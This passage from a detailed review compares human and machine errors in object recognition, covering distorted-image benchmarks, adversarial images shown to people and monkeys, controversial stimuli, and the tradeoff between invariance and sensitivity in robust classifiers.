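where s is the standard deviation of the logits without distortion. On clear pictures, the mean logit was 2.14 and s was 0.28. A distortion that brought the mean logit down to 0, which corresponds to 50 percent accuracy, would therefore score −2.14 / 0.28, or about −7.6.

A statistical model sorted the distortions into four groups by this score: pictures about as easy as the originals, moderately hard ones ("near"), very hard ones ("far"), and extreme ones on which people do no better than chance. Xu and colleagues then compared 31 models with people on the near and far groups. For each model, they averaged error consistency and misclassification agreement and divided the result by the same average for pairs of people.

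Vision-language models were the most consistently human-like. These were versions of CLIP and BLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, not the newer chat models tested on illusions. The order of the other two types depended on the difficulty. On moderately hard pictures, convolutional networks, which build up their answer from small neighbouring regions, were about as human-like as the vision-language models, and both were ahead of vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly. On very hard pictures, the transformers drew level with the vision-language models and the convolutional networks fell behind. (The paper's introduction has convolutional networks and transformers the wrong way round, but its results are clear.)

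No model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other, but part of the evidence is more favourable to the default claim. On moderately hard pictures, several models came close to people on one measure, misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers who both fail choose the same wrong category. Xu and colleagues think that moderate damage can leave a "false lead" in a picture, which draws different observers to the same wrong answer. The models can't have copied these mistakes, because none had learned from people's answers to the distorted pictures. However, each condition had only four people, so human agreement was estimated from just six pairs.

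#### When people can only guess

People were not reliably better than chance in 11 of the 65 distorted conditions, and Xu and colleagues left the extreme group out of the comparison with models. When two people are guessing, they miss different pictures and give different wrong answers, so both measures are low even between people. Dividing a model's score by a near-zero human score would also produce a meaningless ratio.

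A face too blurred for anyone to name is often a failure of this kind. People know they have failed, but they don't agree on a particular wrong name, so a machine has no consistent human error to copy. Whether a machine must also fail to give the right name depends, as with the blurred portraits earlier, on how much information is left in the photograph.

### Where people fail and machines don't have to

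Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed *LAION-C* around distortions that were unlikely to be in models' training data, since blur and noise are common in photographs from the web. The six distortions include rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures and covering it with stickers. Nineteen people gave 11,400 answers in all, with 2.5 seconds to look at each picture, much longer than in the earlier tests.

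The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions. They were far ahead when stickers or geometric shapes covered parts of the object, but people beat every model on the strongest version of a distortion that redraws the picture as bent vertical lines. The models were much more accurate than older ones, but their mistakes were not clearly more like people's, since error consistency between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as before.

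Li and colleagues then trained one model further on more than 336,000 distorted photographs that kept their correct labels. Its accuracy rose from 24.6 to 67.4 percent on pictures with stickers and from 45.2 to 80.6 percent on mosaics. The gains were especially large for the strongest distortions, which the researchers had adjusted until either people or a standard model could only guess. The pictures therefore still contained much of the information needed for recognition. The model probably used cues that people don't, but a machine clearly doesn't have to fail on such a picture just because people do.

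### Confusions that run in one direction

Even a model that misses the same pictures as people may confuse categories differently. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, examined whether observers confuse two categories equally often in both directions. If an observer labels 20 percent of cats as dogs but 6 percent of dogs as cats, the imbalance for that pair is 0.14. Using the distorted photographs from 2018, the researchers calculated how many pairs of categories had any imbalance and the average size of the imbalance in those pairs.

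| | Pairs with an imbalance | Average imbalance in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 0.042 |
| All networks together | 54% | 0.141 |
| Networks trained on one distortion | 50% | 0.030 |
| Networks trained on mixed noise | 58% | 0.025 |

People had many weak imbalances, while the networks had fewer and much stronger ones. The networks' wrong answers tended to fall into a few categories, such as "bottle" for ResNet-152, though these categories changed with the distortion. Training on distortions removed the strong imbalances, but the networks' confusions were still spread over fewer pairs of categories than people's.

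The difference in strength is more convincing than the difference in the number of pairs, because even a tiny imbalance counts, so more trials will turn up more pairs. Caglar and colleagues found that individual people had imbalances in fewer pairs than the group did, apparently for this reason. But every individual's average imbalance was also well below the ordinary networks' average.

A repeat of the analysis on newer models, including CLIP and others that rank as the most human-like on error consistency (κ), found imbalances in about 50 percent of pairs, compared with 92 percent for people on the same data. A high κ therefore doesn't mean that a model mixes up the same categories as people, or in the same direction.

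### Similar mistakes from missing detail

A high κ doesn't mean that a model recognises objects as people do. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test pictures before giving them to a version of CLIP, without retraining it. Blurring alone raised the model's κ with people from 0.28 to 0.37, more than half of the way to the average of 0.43 between people.

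Blurring also lowered the model's accuracy from 78 to 72 percent, the same as people's. That alone could raise κ, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because Imagen, an image generator that other researchers had adapted to classify pictures, was 71 percent accurate but had a κ of only 0.31. They had suggested that Imagen was unusually human-like because it had learned to generate images. Wolff and colleagues point out that Imagen also shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, and that doing the same to CLIP's input was enough to raise CLIP's κ to 0.35.

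The most effective blur removed roughly the detail that people miss when they see a picture for only 200 milliseconds. Wolff and colleagues also tuned a filter directly on people's right and wrong answers. This filter was mostly a blur too, and it reached 0.38.

Blurring didn't change the model's weights, so the model hadn't learned a more human way of recognising objects. It made more human-like mistakes because it had lost detail that people had lost too. Systems that use the same strategy should make similar mistakes, but similar mistakes don't prove that they use the same strategy. The 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues illustrates this with two sorting programs, which can work by different steps and always give the same output. But human vision also loses fine detail in a brief glance, so the blurred model shares one cause of human error.

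Wolff and colleagues calculate that a model could agree with people on this benchmark more closely than people agree with each other, with a κ of up to 0.674 compared with 0.43. This is presumably because a model could make only the mistakes that many people share, while each person also makes some of their own. To reach that maximum, the model would have to be wrong on about a third of the pictures. As its accuracy approaches 100 percent, its κ has to approach 0, so developers who keep improving accuracy on these pictures will eventually make their models less human-like by this measure.

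Errors caused by missing detail still count in favour of the default claim, but they are a poor guide to errors that people make when all the detail is visible. If a network fails on the same blurred photographs as people, that gives us little reason to expect it to misjudge the lengths of two sharply drawn lines with fins.

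## Showing people the images that fool machines

Researchers can also start by building a picture that makes a network fail, then show it to people and check whether their answers change too. This looked unpromising at first, because someone who looks at an altered photograph of a cat still sees a cat. Elsayed and colleagues noted in 2018 that such alterations were commonly thought not to affect people, but that nobody had tested this thoroughly.

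### A glimpse of an altered picture

Elsayed and colleagues relied on perturbations transferring from machines to people, and made this more likely by building each one to fool ten networks at once. They placed a simulated retina in front of the networks to blur each picture more towards its edges, as the eye does. This kept the attack from depending on detail that people can't see. They changed pixels by up to 32 of 255 grey levels, enough for people to notice but too little to hide the animal.

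The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by bursts of random noise, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Other sessions used spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. The short glimpse limits feedback between brain areas, which should make human vision work more like a network that processes a picture in a single pass. It also makes people unsure enough that even a slight influence could change some of their answers. They got only about 75 percent of the unaltered photographs right.

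People made more mistakes on the altered pictures. But almost any added noise makes a picture harder to recognise, so Elsayed and colleagues also turned each perturbation upside down before adding it. This changes the pixels by the same amounts, but the pattern no longer lines up with the animal. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two networks outside the original ten on fewer than 1.5 percent of pictures, while the upright ones succeeded 57 to 89 percent of the time. People also did worse with the upright perturbations than the flipped ones in 61 of the 91 pairings of a participant with a group of images. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which apparently used the same participants, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the increase in errors.

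This control doesn't rule out the possibility that a perturbation lined up with the animal causes more mistakes by covering its ears or blurring its outline, without making the cat look any more like a dog. Elsayed and colleagues therefore added trials on which every answer was wrong. For example, they altered a photograph of an aeroplane towards "dog" and made people choose between "cat" and "dog". Hiding parts of an aeroplane gives people no reason to prefer "dog", but they chose the targeted category more than half the time in all three groups. The bias was clear when they answered quickly but not statistically significant when they answered slowly.

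So the perturbations push human vision in the same direction as the networks, at least when people see the images only briefly. This doesn't show that people can be fooled as thoroughly as the networks. Wichmann and Geirhos object that the experiment used only pairs of similar categories, and tested people under conditions in which they make many mistakes anyway. The pictures were also so large on the screen that much of each one fell outside the sharp centre of vision.

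It is also unclear why the effect mostly disappears when people have more time. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback connections in the brain may make people more robust, or that people may remain vulnerable to perturbations that nobody can find by attacking networks without such feedback. Some of the original effect may also have come from something other than dog-like features. Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs and found an error rate of 13.5 percent with the perturbation and 8.9 percent with the flipped control. They accept that the perturbation may have hidden useful parts of some pictures.

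### Guessing the machine's answer

People may also notice what a network responds to without being fooled themselves. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested this by asking people to "think like a machine". Many of the pictures were meaningless patterns that networks label as familiar objects. The network AlexNet, for example, labels a round golden blob a bagel. Participants saw a pattern with two labels, AlexNet's answer and one taken from another pattern, and guessed which was AlexNet's. They were right 74 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

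This could come from very crude cues, since a bagel is closer in colour to the blob than most things are. Zhou and Firestone therefore replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel". People still tended to pick AlexNet's first choice. They also did better than chance when they chose from all 48 labels, and when the instructions asked what the picture was without mentioning a machine.

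Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of participants who did better than chance, which was often about 90 percent. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and calculated how often people agreed with the network.

| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
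| Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| One of 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Match a label to one of eight patterns like television static | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Guess which digit the network saw in an altered one | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |

The two measures differ most with 48 labels. Someone who guesses on 48 pictures will match the network once on average, so two matches already count as above chance. The analysis also counted half of the people with exactly one match. If X is the number of matches, a group of blindfolded participants would score

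P(X ≥ 2) + ½ P(X = 1) = 0.264 + ½ × 0.372 ≈ 0.45.

Forty-five percent of people who couldn't see the pictures would appear to agree with the network. The real participants did much better, but none of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels agreed with AlexNet on even half of the pictures. Much of the agreement came from a few patterns, including one that looks like a chain-link fence. On 21 of the 48 pictures, agreement was at or below chance.

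Dujmović and colleagues then changed the answer options. AlexNet classifies one pattern, a fluorescent orange curve, as a volcano. "Volcano" is an easy guess when the other options are random, but not when they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also have a glowing orange curve. With such competing labels for ten patterns, people's agreement with AlexNet fell from 49.8 to 28.5 percent, where chance was 25 percent. AlexNet still gave its own labels more than 99 percent confidence with all 1,000 categories available.

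The choice of pictures mattered as much. When Dujmović and colleagues kept the same ten categories but used the patterns that other people had rated least like the object, people's agreement with the networks fell below chance. Agreement on static-like patterns that the researchers made themselves was at chance overall, and no individual pattern did significantly better. Even for patterns that fooled at least nine out of ten networks, people given competing labels agreed with the networks slightly less often than expected by chance, although the networks agreed with one another more than 90 percent of the time.

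*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), an earlier version of Zhou and Firestone's paper, suggests that people may miss some perturbations because their acuity and sensitivity to contrast are limited, not because they recognise objects differently. That is plausible for very faint noise. But Dujmović and colleagues point out that a single method produced both patterns that people could guess and patterns that they couldn't, and that other attacks use changes anyone can see, such as a new colour or an unusual pose.

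Even high agreement on this task wouldn't mean that people make the network's error. People who guess "bagel" have understood what the network might be responding to, but most presumably don't believe they are looking at a bagel. Zhou and Firestone had to rule out the original digit as an answer when they tested the altered digits, because people still saw the original.

### Tiny changes and unlimited time

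Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether small perturbations could influence people. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and could look for as long as they liked. In one experiment, both pictures might show an omelette, with one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Some participants had to say which looked more like a cat. Since both pictures plainly showed the same omelette, they couldn't base their answer on the omelette itself.

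The researchers asked about both targets, "cat" in some blocks of trials and "truck" in others. Someone who always chose the sharper or less damaged picture would give the same answer to both questions and score 50 percent overall. A score above 50 percent means the choice depends on which category the perturbation targeted.

Each of the three main experiments had nearly 400 participants and used perturbations of at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 grey levels out of 255. Averaged over these sizes, people chose the picture that the networks favoured about 53 to 57 percent of the time. Even changes of at most 2 levels reliably biased people's choices. At that size, in the experiment with two targets, people chose the favoured picture 52 percent of the time, while a network that had not been used to make the pictures chose it 85.3 percent of the time.

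A perturbation can bias people's choices by two percentage points without changing what anyone sees in the picture. Suppose each picture gives a person a slightly noisy impression of how cat-like it is, and the person chooses the picture with the stronger impression. Let Δ be the amount the perturbation adds to that impression, and s the standard deviation of the noise in the difference between the two impressions. The person then chooses the picture perturbed toward "cat" with probability Φ(Δ/s), which is 0.52 when Δ is about 0.05s. Now suppose an omelette would have to become 4s more cat-like before anyone called it a cat. The perturbation has moved it about one eightieth of the way, which is enough to change some choices between two nearly identical pictures but not what people say the picture shows.

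When Veerabadran and colleagues showed single altered pictures and asked for the category, people made relatively few errors, even with changes of up to 16 levels. The experiments show that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same faint patterns, but not that they make the same mistakes, because a person who picks the slightly more cat-like omelette hasn't mistaken an omelette for a cat.

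People's sensitivity to these perturbations doesn't seem to depend on the network being built like the brain. Perturbations made with convolutional networks and with vision transformers, which weren't modeled on the visual system, both biased people's choices. When participants compared the two kinds, they more often picked the transformer version as closer to the target. The transformer perturbations also followed the edges of objects more closely. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks have both picked up subtle regularities in natural images. If so, the overlap comes from the images themselves, and people needn't have passed it on through their labels.

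### Pictures built on robust models

All of these effects are small, and the perturbations came mainly from ordinary networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that perturbations built on robust models had a much larger effect than those built on ordinary ones. They used four versions of ResNet-50, one trained in the ordinary way and three trained adversarially with perturbations of increasing size.

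They measured size by Euclidean distance. If δ is the list of changes to all 150,528 pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit was

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …) ≤ 30.

The largest possible distance between two pictures is √150,528, or about 388, and the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs is about 130. A perturbation of 30 is less than a quarter of that typical distance. Spread evenly, it would change each value by 7.7 percent of its range, or about 20 grey levels. Random noise of this size doesn't stop people from recognising objects.

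The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds with no noise afterwards, and chose from nine animal categories. At the full size of 30, perturbations from the most effective robust model made people give something other than the original category about 90 percent of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it about 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 11. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network had almost no effect. (These rates include a correction for careless answers.)

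Changing the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect doesn't depend on seeing the image only briefly. The starting picture also doesn't need to resemble the target, since people chose the intended animal 55 percent of the time with arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media.

A large enough change can turn any picture into any other, so Gaziv and colleagues also blended real photographs of the target animal into the originals, up to the same limit. At a typical distance of 130 between the two pictures, a perturbation of 30 allows a blend of about 77 percent original and 23 percent target. These blends didn't make people more likely to choose the target, so the robust model's perturbations were a much more efficient way to make a picture look like a different animal.

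A likely reason is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore the faint patterns that make ordinary networks easy to attack. To change a robust model's answer, an attacker has to alter larger features such as fur, eyes and outlines, which people use too. Attacks made with a model trained on perturbations of size 1 affected people less than attacks made with one trained at size 3, and training at size 10 brought no further improvement. People still typically needed a perturbation about twice as large as the model did for the same disruption.

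It is harder to say whether people were wrong about these pictures. Gaziv and colleagues counted an answer as an error if it differed from the label of the original photograph, but that label may no longer fit the altered picture. Elsayed and colleagues' viewers could identify the original animal when they had time, whereas viewing for up to 800 milliseconds didn't help in Gaziv and colleagues' study. If people keep seeing a cat in a picture that originally showed a dog, it may be more accurate to say that the model has produced a picture of a cat. The results for pictures that started as random noise support this interpretation, because people reported the intended animal 70 percent of the time even though there was no original animal to misidentify.

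On either reading, people and the robust model respond to many of the same changes, but calling their matching answers a shared error requires further argument.

### Recordings from monkeys and people

A perturbation could change the activity of many neurons in the visual system without changing a person's answer. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes by recording from the inferior temporal cortex of three macaque monkeys. This area is the last stage of the visual pathway that supports object recognition.

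On the first day, they recorded how about ten sites responded to more than 10,000 photographs. Overnight, they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to these responses and used it to alter new photographs, aiming to raise the activity at a chosen site without affecting the others. The alterations were nearly imperceptible. They showed the monkeys the altered photographs the next day. At one site, the neurons near the electrode had together produced between 54 and 294 spikes a second for the original photographs, and they averaged 514 for the altered ones.

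The researchers also tried to produce specific patterns of activity across several sites. The intended change was about two and a half times as large as the unintended one, although the model had predicted a stronger and more precise effect. Small perturbations can therefore have large effects deep in a primate's visual system. But the monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a dot, so nobody knows whether the pictures looked different to them. The researchers suggest that many patterns of activity in this area may correspond to the same percept.

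This experiment used only a robust model, so it doesn't show whether a standard one would have done worse. Other work suggests that it would. In a 2022 monkey study that Gaziv and colleagues cite, Guo, Lee and colleagues found that robust models could identify very small perturbations that neurons were unexpectedly sensitive to. In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared how well a standard ResNet-50 and a robust version could control neurons in the same area. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by the same team as evidence that robust models give stronger control.

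A model's accuracy in predicting responses to ordinary photographs is a poor guide to this ability. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) report in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* that models that predict well can still fail to control neurons. Agreement with human labels was also a poor guide to how classifiers work.

In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (2025), McNeal and Ratan Murty found the same weakness in models of the human brain. They fitted 14 standard networks and several robust ones to existing scans of four people who had looked at 1,000 photographs. The models predicted activity in areas that respond strongly to faces, bodies or places, and the standard networks were about equally accurate. The researchers then altered the photographs by a Euclidean distance of 5, which a pilot test suggested people couldn't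 detect. The standard models' predictions often changed drastically. For example, an imperceptible change to a photograph of a face moved one model's prediction for the face area far outside its expected range. The robust models' predictions changed much less. Perturbations made with one standard model often had little effect on another, while those made with robust models carried over better and produced more meaningful changes.

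Nobody showed these altered pictures to people in a scanner, though. McNeal and Ratan Murty assume that if people can't see a change, a good model of the brain shouldn't react to it. The monkey recordings make this assumption less safe, because nearly imperceptible changes had large effects in them. The two kinds of data aren't directly comparable, since a scan averages over far more neurons than an electrode does. But until someone scans people while they look at these pictures, we can't assume that a model's prediction is correct just because it stays steady when a picture is altered.

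Scans of human brains provide a little direct evidence. Veerabadran and colleagues cite work by Han and colleagues, who found that early visual areas respond differently to adversarial perturbations than to random noise. The human brain therefore registers something about these patterns, as it must if they influence people's choices.

### Whether people have adversarial examples

The dispute over whether people have adversarial examples is partly about definition, but it also includes a testable prediction, the crocodile conjecture of Wichmann and Geirhos. They doubt that changing each pixel by 1 percent could make people see bananas as a crocodile, because people rely heavily on shape, and such small changes can't alter an object's shape or boundaries much. Borji is also sceptical and argues that because very few adversarial pictures fool people, people and networks must classify images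 in fundamentally different ways.

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), co-written by the machine-learning researcher Stanislav Fort, also treats attacks that fool machines but not people as the clearest sign of a mismatch between the two. It proposes that a model will be robust if the attacks on it typically make sense to people. This fits the results of Gaziv and colleagues, whose robust models produced changes that people could recognise. But those results also show that the mismatch isn't general, because attacks on some robust models transfer well to people, even though attacks on ordinary networks mostly don't.

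Gaziv and colleagues also met several conditions that Wichmann and Geirhos had set a few months earlier. They used 200 milliseconds of central viewing, arbitrary starting photographs and targets chosen in advance. The main condition they didn't meet is size:

| Test | Largest change, as a share of the pixel range | Viewing time | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpses of two similar categories | 12.5% for any pixel | 63–71 ms | Somewhat more errors |
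| Choice between two versions of one photograph | 0.8–6.3% for any pixel | Unlimited | A bias of a few percentage points |
| Pictures built on robust models | 7.7% for a typical pixel, more for some | 200 ms | About 60% choose the intended animal |
| Crocodile conjecture | 1% for any pixel | At least 100–200 ms | Predicted not to see the crocodile |

If every pixel value changes by 1 percent, the Euclidean distance is 0.01 × 388, or about 3.9. The perturbations that changed people's answers so often were nearly eight times as large. The smallest perturbations that Veerabadran and colleagues used would be within the 1 percent limit, but they only biased a choice between two versions. Neither experiment changed what people reported seeing while staying within the limit. The crocodile conjecture has therefore not been refuted, but the broader idea that human vision is stable under *any* change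 well short of a different photograph looks wrong.

Smaller perturbations could still work on people. Gaziv and colleagues regard their success rates as lower bounds, because they had to search with a model that is only partly like a person. Reznik and colleagues mention a suggestion by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that each person may have peculiar weaknesses, which would stay hidden because experimenters can't easily target one individual. Nobody has found such a weakness, but failing to find one with today's models is only modest evidence that there are none.

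### From machine to person and back

When a machine's adversarial example also fools people, both have failed on the same picture, provided that its original label still fits. Human and machine failures therefore overlap to some extent. But we can't infer from this how likely a machine is to fail on a picture that fools people, because the researchers selected the pictures by attacking a machine.

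Suppose that 1,000 pictures fool people, 100 fool a network, and 90 fool both. Then 90 percent of the network's failures transfer to people, but only 9 percent of the human failures transfer to the network. The 90 percent disruption rate for robust models comes from starting with the network's failures, so those models could still get most human illusions right. Reznik and colleagues make the related point that failures can transfer because two systems partly correspond, even if they draw the boundaries between categories in different places.

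A failure to transfer in one direction also doesn't imply a failure in the other. A network could use every feature people use, plus thousands of faint patterns that people ignore. The smallest change that fooled it would alter only the faint patterns, and people wouldn't notice. Yet a picture that misled people by altering an animal's shape might mislead the network too. So although perturbations made to fool ordinary networks affect people only weakly, this doesn't show that those networks are immune to pictures that fool people.

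To measure transfer from people to machines, researchers would have to select pictures by their effect on people and then show them to a machine. For subtle alterations, they could show people several slightly altered versions of a picture of a dog, keep the one that looks most like a cat, alter it again and repeat. This would be slow because each step needs new human judgements, whereas an attack on a network needs only computation. But the pictures would be chosen without exploiting any network's weaknesses, so if a network also called them cats, that would be much better evidence that the human failure carries over to machines.

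## Searching for images on which people and machines disagree

Selecting pictures by their effect on people is slow. A quicker method is to have a computer search for pictures on which two machines disagree, and only then ask people what they see. Nobody can agree with both machines, so each picture reveals a difference between people and at least one machine. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) introduced this method in *Controversial stimuli*, which is also their name for the pictures.

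### Why ordinary pictures hide disagreements

Suppose two classifiers each get 99 percent of ordinary pictures right. They can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 2 percent of the pictures. A test set of 10,000 pictures then contains at most 200 on which a person's answer could favour one classifier over the other, but a search can look beyond those 200.

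A search can also expose a classifier that gives the same labels as people but relies on different evidence. Golan and colleagues imagine a network that tells pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in the image, because owners photograph their pets with phones while professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. The network would mistake a wolf photographed with a phone for a pet.

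To find a picture that model A classifies as a 7 and model B as a 3, Golan and colleagues start from random noise and adjust the pixels to raise the score

C(x) = min{P_A(7 | x), 1 − P_A(3 | x), P_B(3 | x), 1 − P_B(7 | x)}.

If A gives "7" a probability of 0.9 and "3" a probability of 0.05, while B gives "3" a probability of 0.8 and "7" a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.8. They kept only pictures that scored at least 0.75. The search needs no limit ε because it doesn't assume that an original label still fits. Someone has to establish the right answer only once, after the search.

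Thirty people rated 720 of these pictures and 100 ordinary handwritten digits, giving the probability that each digit from 0 to 9 was present. They could rate all ten at zero, and Golan and colleagues adapted the nine models to allow this too. Even so, when the search looked for images on which two standard classifiers disagreed, it usually produced fooling images, which look meaningless to people but which a network confidently assigns to a category. One of the classifiers had been trained on pictures without digits, yet it still detected digits in the fooling images.

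The model that best predicted people's ratings has instead learned what each digit looks like, and it chooses the digit that best accounts for the picture. But on the 100 ordinary digits, the standard classifiers predicted people's ratings better than this model did, so a different model would have come first in an experiment that used only ordinary digits. Over the whole set, no model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of other people's ratings did.

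*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) shows the same advantage of searching. Six models made similar predictions about which randomly sampled faces look alike, but their predictions differed clearly on faces chosen to make the models disagree.

### Two ways to disagree about a digit

Take a handwritten 3 that a person and a machine both read correctly, and alter it. With f for the machine's answer and h for the person's, as before, they can come apart in two ways:

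- The machine is too sensitive: f(x′) ≠ f(x) but h(x′) = h(x). Faint noise turns the machine's answer into "5" while people still see a 3.
- The machine is too invariant: f(x′) = f(x) but h(x′) ≠ h(x). A few strokes turn the 3 into a 5 for people, and the machine still answers "3".

Most work on adversarial examples deals with classifiers that are too sensitive to small changes in a picture. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) drew attention to classifiers whose output stays the same when a picture changes in ways that matter. They built a network that can run backwards, from its final values to a picture. Some of those values determine the category, and the classifier ignores the rest. When they combined the category values from one photograph with the ignored values from another and ran the network backwards, the result looked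 like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet categories as it gave the first photograph. An attack on an ordinary network, ResNet-152, had much the same effect.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the training objective, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using all the evidence for it. If texture alone is enough to identify the training photographs, the network can ignore shape.

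They also point out that when there is no limit on the size of the change, one picture can illustrate both faults, depending only on which picture it was made from. Suppose people read a picture as a 5 and the machine reads it as a 3. Someone who made it from a 3 will say that the machine missed a real change, while someone who made it from another 5 will say that an irrelevant change misled the machine.

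Invariance is a fault only when the alteration changes the correct answer. If the altered digit really is a 5, the machine should have changed its answer. But the fins that make two equal lines look unequal only mislead people, so a machine is right to give the same answer with or without them.

### How a defence can make things worse

Adversarial training, the usual fix for excessive sensitivity, trains the machine to give the same answer for all pictures within a set distance of each training picture. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show why this can cause excessive invariance. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that makes people read a particular 3 as another digit, such as a 5. Because pixel distance doesn't match human judgement, people may still see a 3 after a change larger than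 ε*, such as a slight shift of the whole digit.

1. If the developer sets ε below ε*, the larger but harmless change lies outside the protected neighbourhood, and the machine may get it wrong.
2. If the developer sets ε above ε*, the neighbourhood contains the picture that people read as a 5, and training pushes the machine to call it a 3.

No choice of ε avoids both problems. A distance measure that always matched human judgement would avoid them, but finding one is as hard as the original task, because anyone who had it could classify a new picture perfectly by copying the label of the nearest labelled picture.

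Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that takes a picture of a digit, finds a similar-looking training picture of a different digit, and copies as little of it as possible onto the first. Forty people then labelled the results. When the program could change a few pixels by any amount, at least 70 percent of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 55 of 100 pictures. The successful changes affected 26 pixels on average. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

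They then measured how often classifiers agreed with people, using only the altered pictures whose human label had changed:

| Pictures | Classifier with no defence | Classifier defended against that kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered digits | 99% | 99% |
| A few pixels changed by any amount | 80% | 38% |
| Any pixel changed by up to 0.3 of its range | 33% | 0% |

The last row is based on few pictures, because at that limit the program clearly changed people's answers for only 21 of 100. But the defended classifiers did worse in every comparison, and the more robust Tramèr and colleagues made a network, the less it agreed with people on these pictures.

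A mathematical guarantee doesn't prevent people and machines from disagreeing. One model was proven to keep the correct original label on 87 percent of the test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On 100 pictures altered within that limit, it gave the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with people only 63 percent of the time. On 50 pictures that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people 12 percent of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label still fits after the change.

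Tramèr and colleagues used digits because researchers had achieved strong robustness only on digits. They expect the same conflict in photographs. In one ImageNet picture, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 19, while random noise of that size is imperceptible. A classifier whose output stayed the same under every change of that size would give the goldfinch and pineapple pictures the same label.

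### Robust models and people on 1,008 generated pictures

Robust models for photographs usually have a much smaller limit, such as 4/255, so they are less likely to ignore changes that matter to people. Reznik and colleagues tested whether the boundaries between categories in such models match people's. They used four robust ImageNet classifiers: two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L).

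When Golan and colleagues adjusted pixels to make robust models disagree, they often produced fooling images. Reznik and colleagues consider those a less direct test, because classifiers learn to tell one object from another, not to tell objects from non-objects. They therefore searched images generated by BigGAN, a program that turns a list of numbers and a chosen category into a picture resembling its training photographs.

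The search went as follows for a picture that model 1 should call a lion and model 2 a golden retriever:

1. The search program proposed 22 sets of inputs to BigGAN. Each had 128 numbers for the picture's content and two that controlled the mix of lion and retriever.
2. BigGAN turned each set into a picture, and both models classified it.
3. The program scored each picture by L = −log P₁(lion | x) − log P₂(retriever | x), which is close to zero only if both models are confident in their different answers.
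4. It moved the next proposals towards the inputs with the lowest L, and repeated this for up to 500 rounds.

Reznik and colleagues ran this for all six pairs of models and all 56 ordered pairs of eight categories, which also included a race car and a tailed frog. They kept the three most controversial pictures for each combination, 1,008 in total (6 × 56 × 3). Sixty people judged 168 pictures each, so ten people judged each picture. Participants chose between the two target categories without a time limit and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

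| Who is compared with an individual person | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four models, on pictures made with it | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same models, on pictures made with two of the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust models, on average | 67.3% |
| Another person | 81.3% |
| The majority of the other people who saw the picture | 85.0–86.8% |

People's uncertainty doesn't explain the four models' low agreement with them. Even on pictures that all ten people classified alike, the models' answers matched theirs only 45 to 55 percent of the time. When people said they were certain, the models matched 48 to 53 percent of their answers, while the majority answer among the other people matched about 93 percent.

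#### Why the first figure had to be near 50 percent

The two models in a pair always gave opposite answers, so each human answer matched exactly one of them. If people agreed with one model 58 percent of the time, they agreed with the other 42 percent of the time. Each model was used for the same number of pictures, so the average rate of agreement across all four had to be 50 percent, however good or bad the models were.

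The method allowed a model to score well above 50 percent. Reznik and colleagues simulated people who shared one model's preferences but disagreed with each other as much as the real participants did. That model agreed with the simulated people 85.5 to 87.9 percent of the time on its own pictures. If one model had scored 86 percent with the real participants, the other three would have averaged 38 percent. The experiment shows that none of the four models agreed with people much more than the others did. It does not show that robust models generally classify pictures no better than a coin toss.

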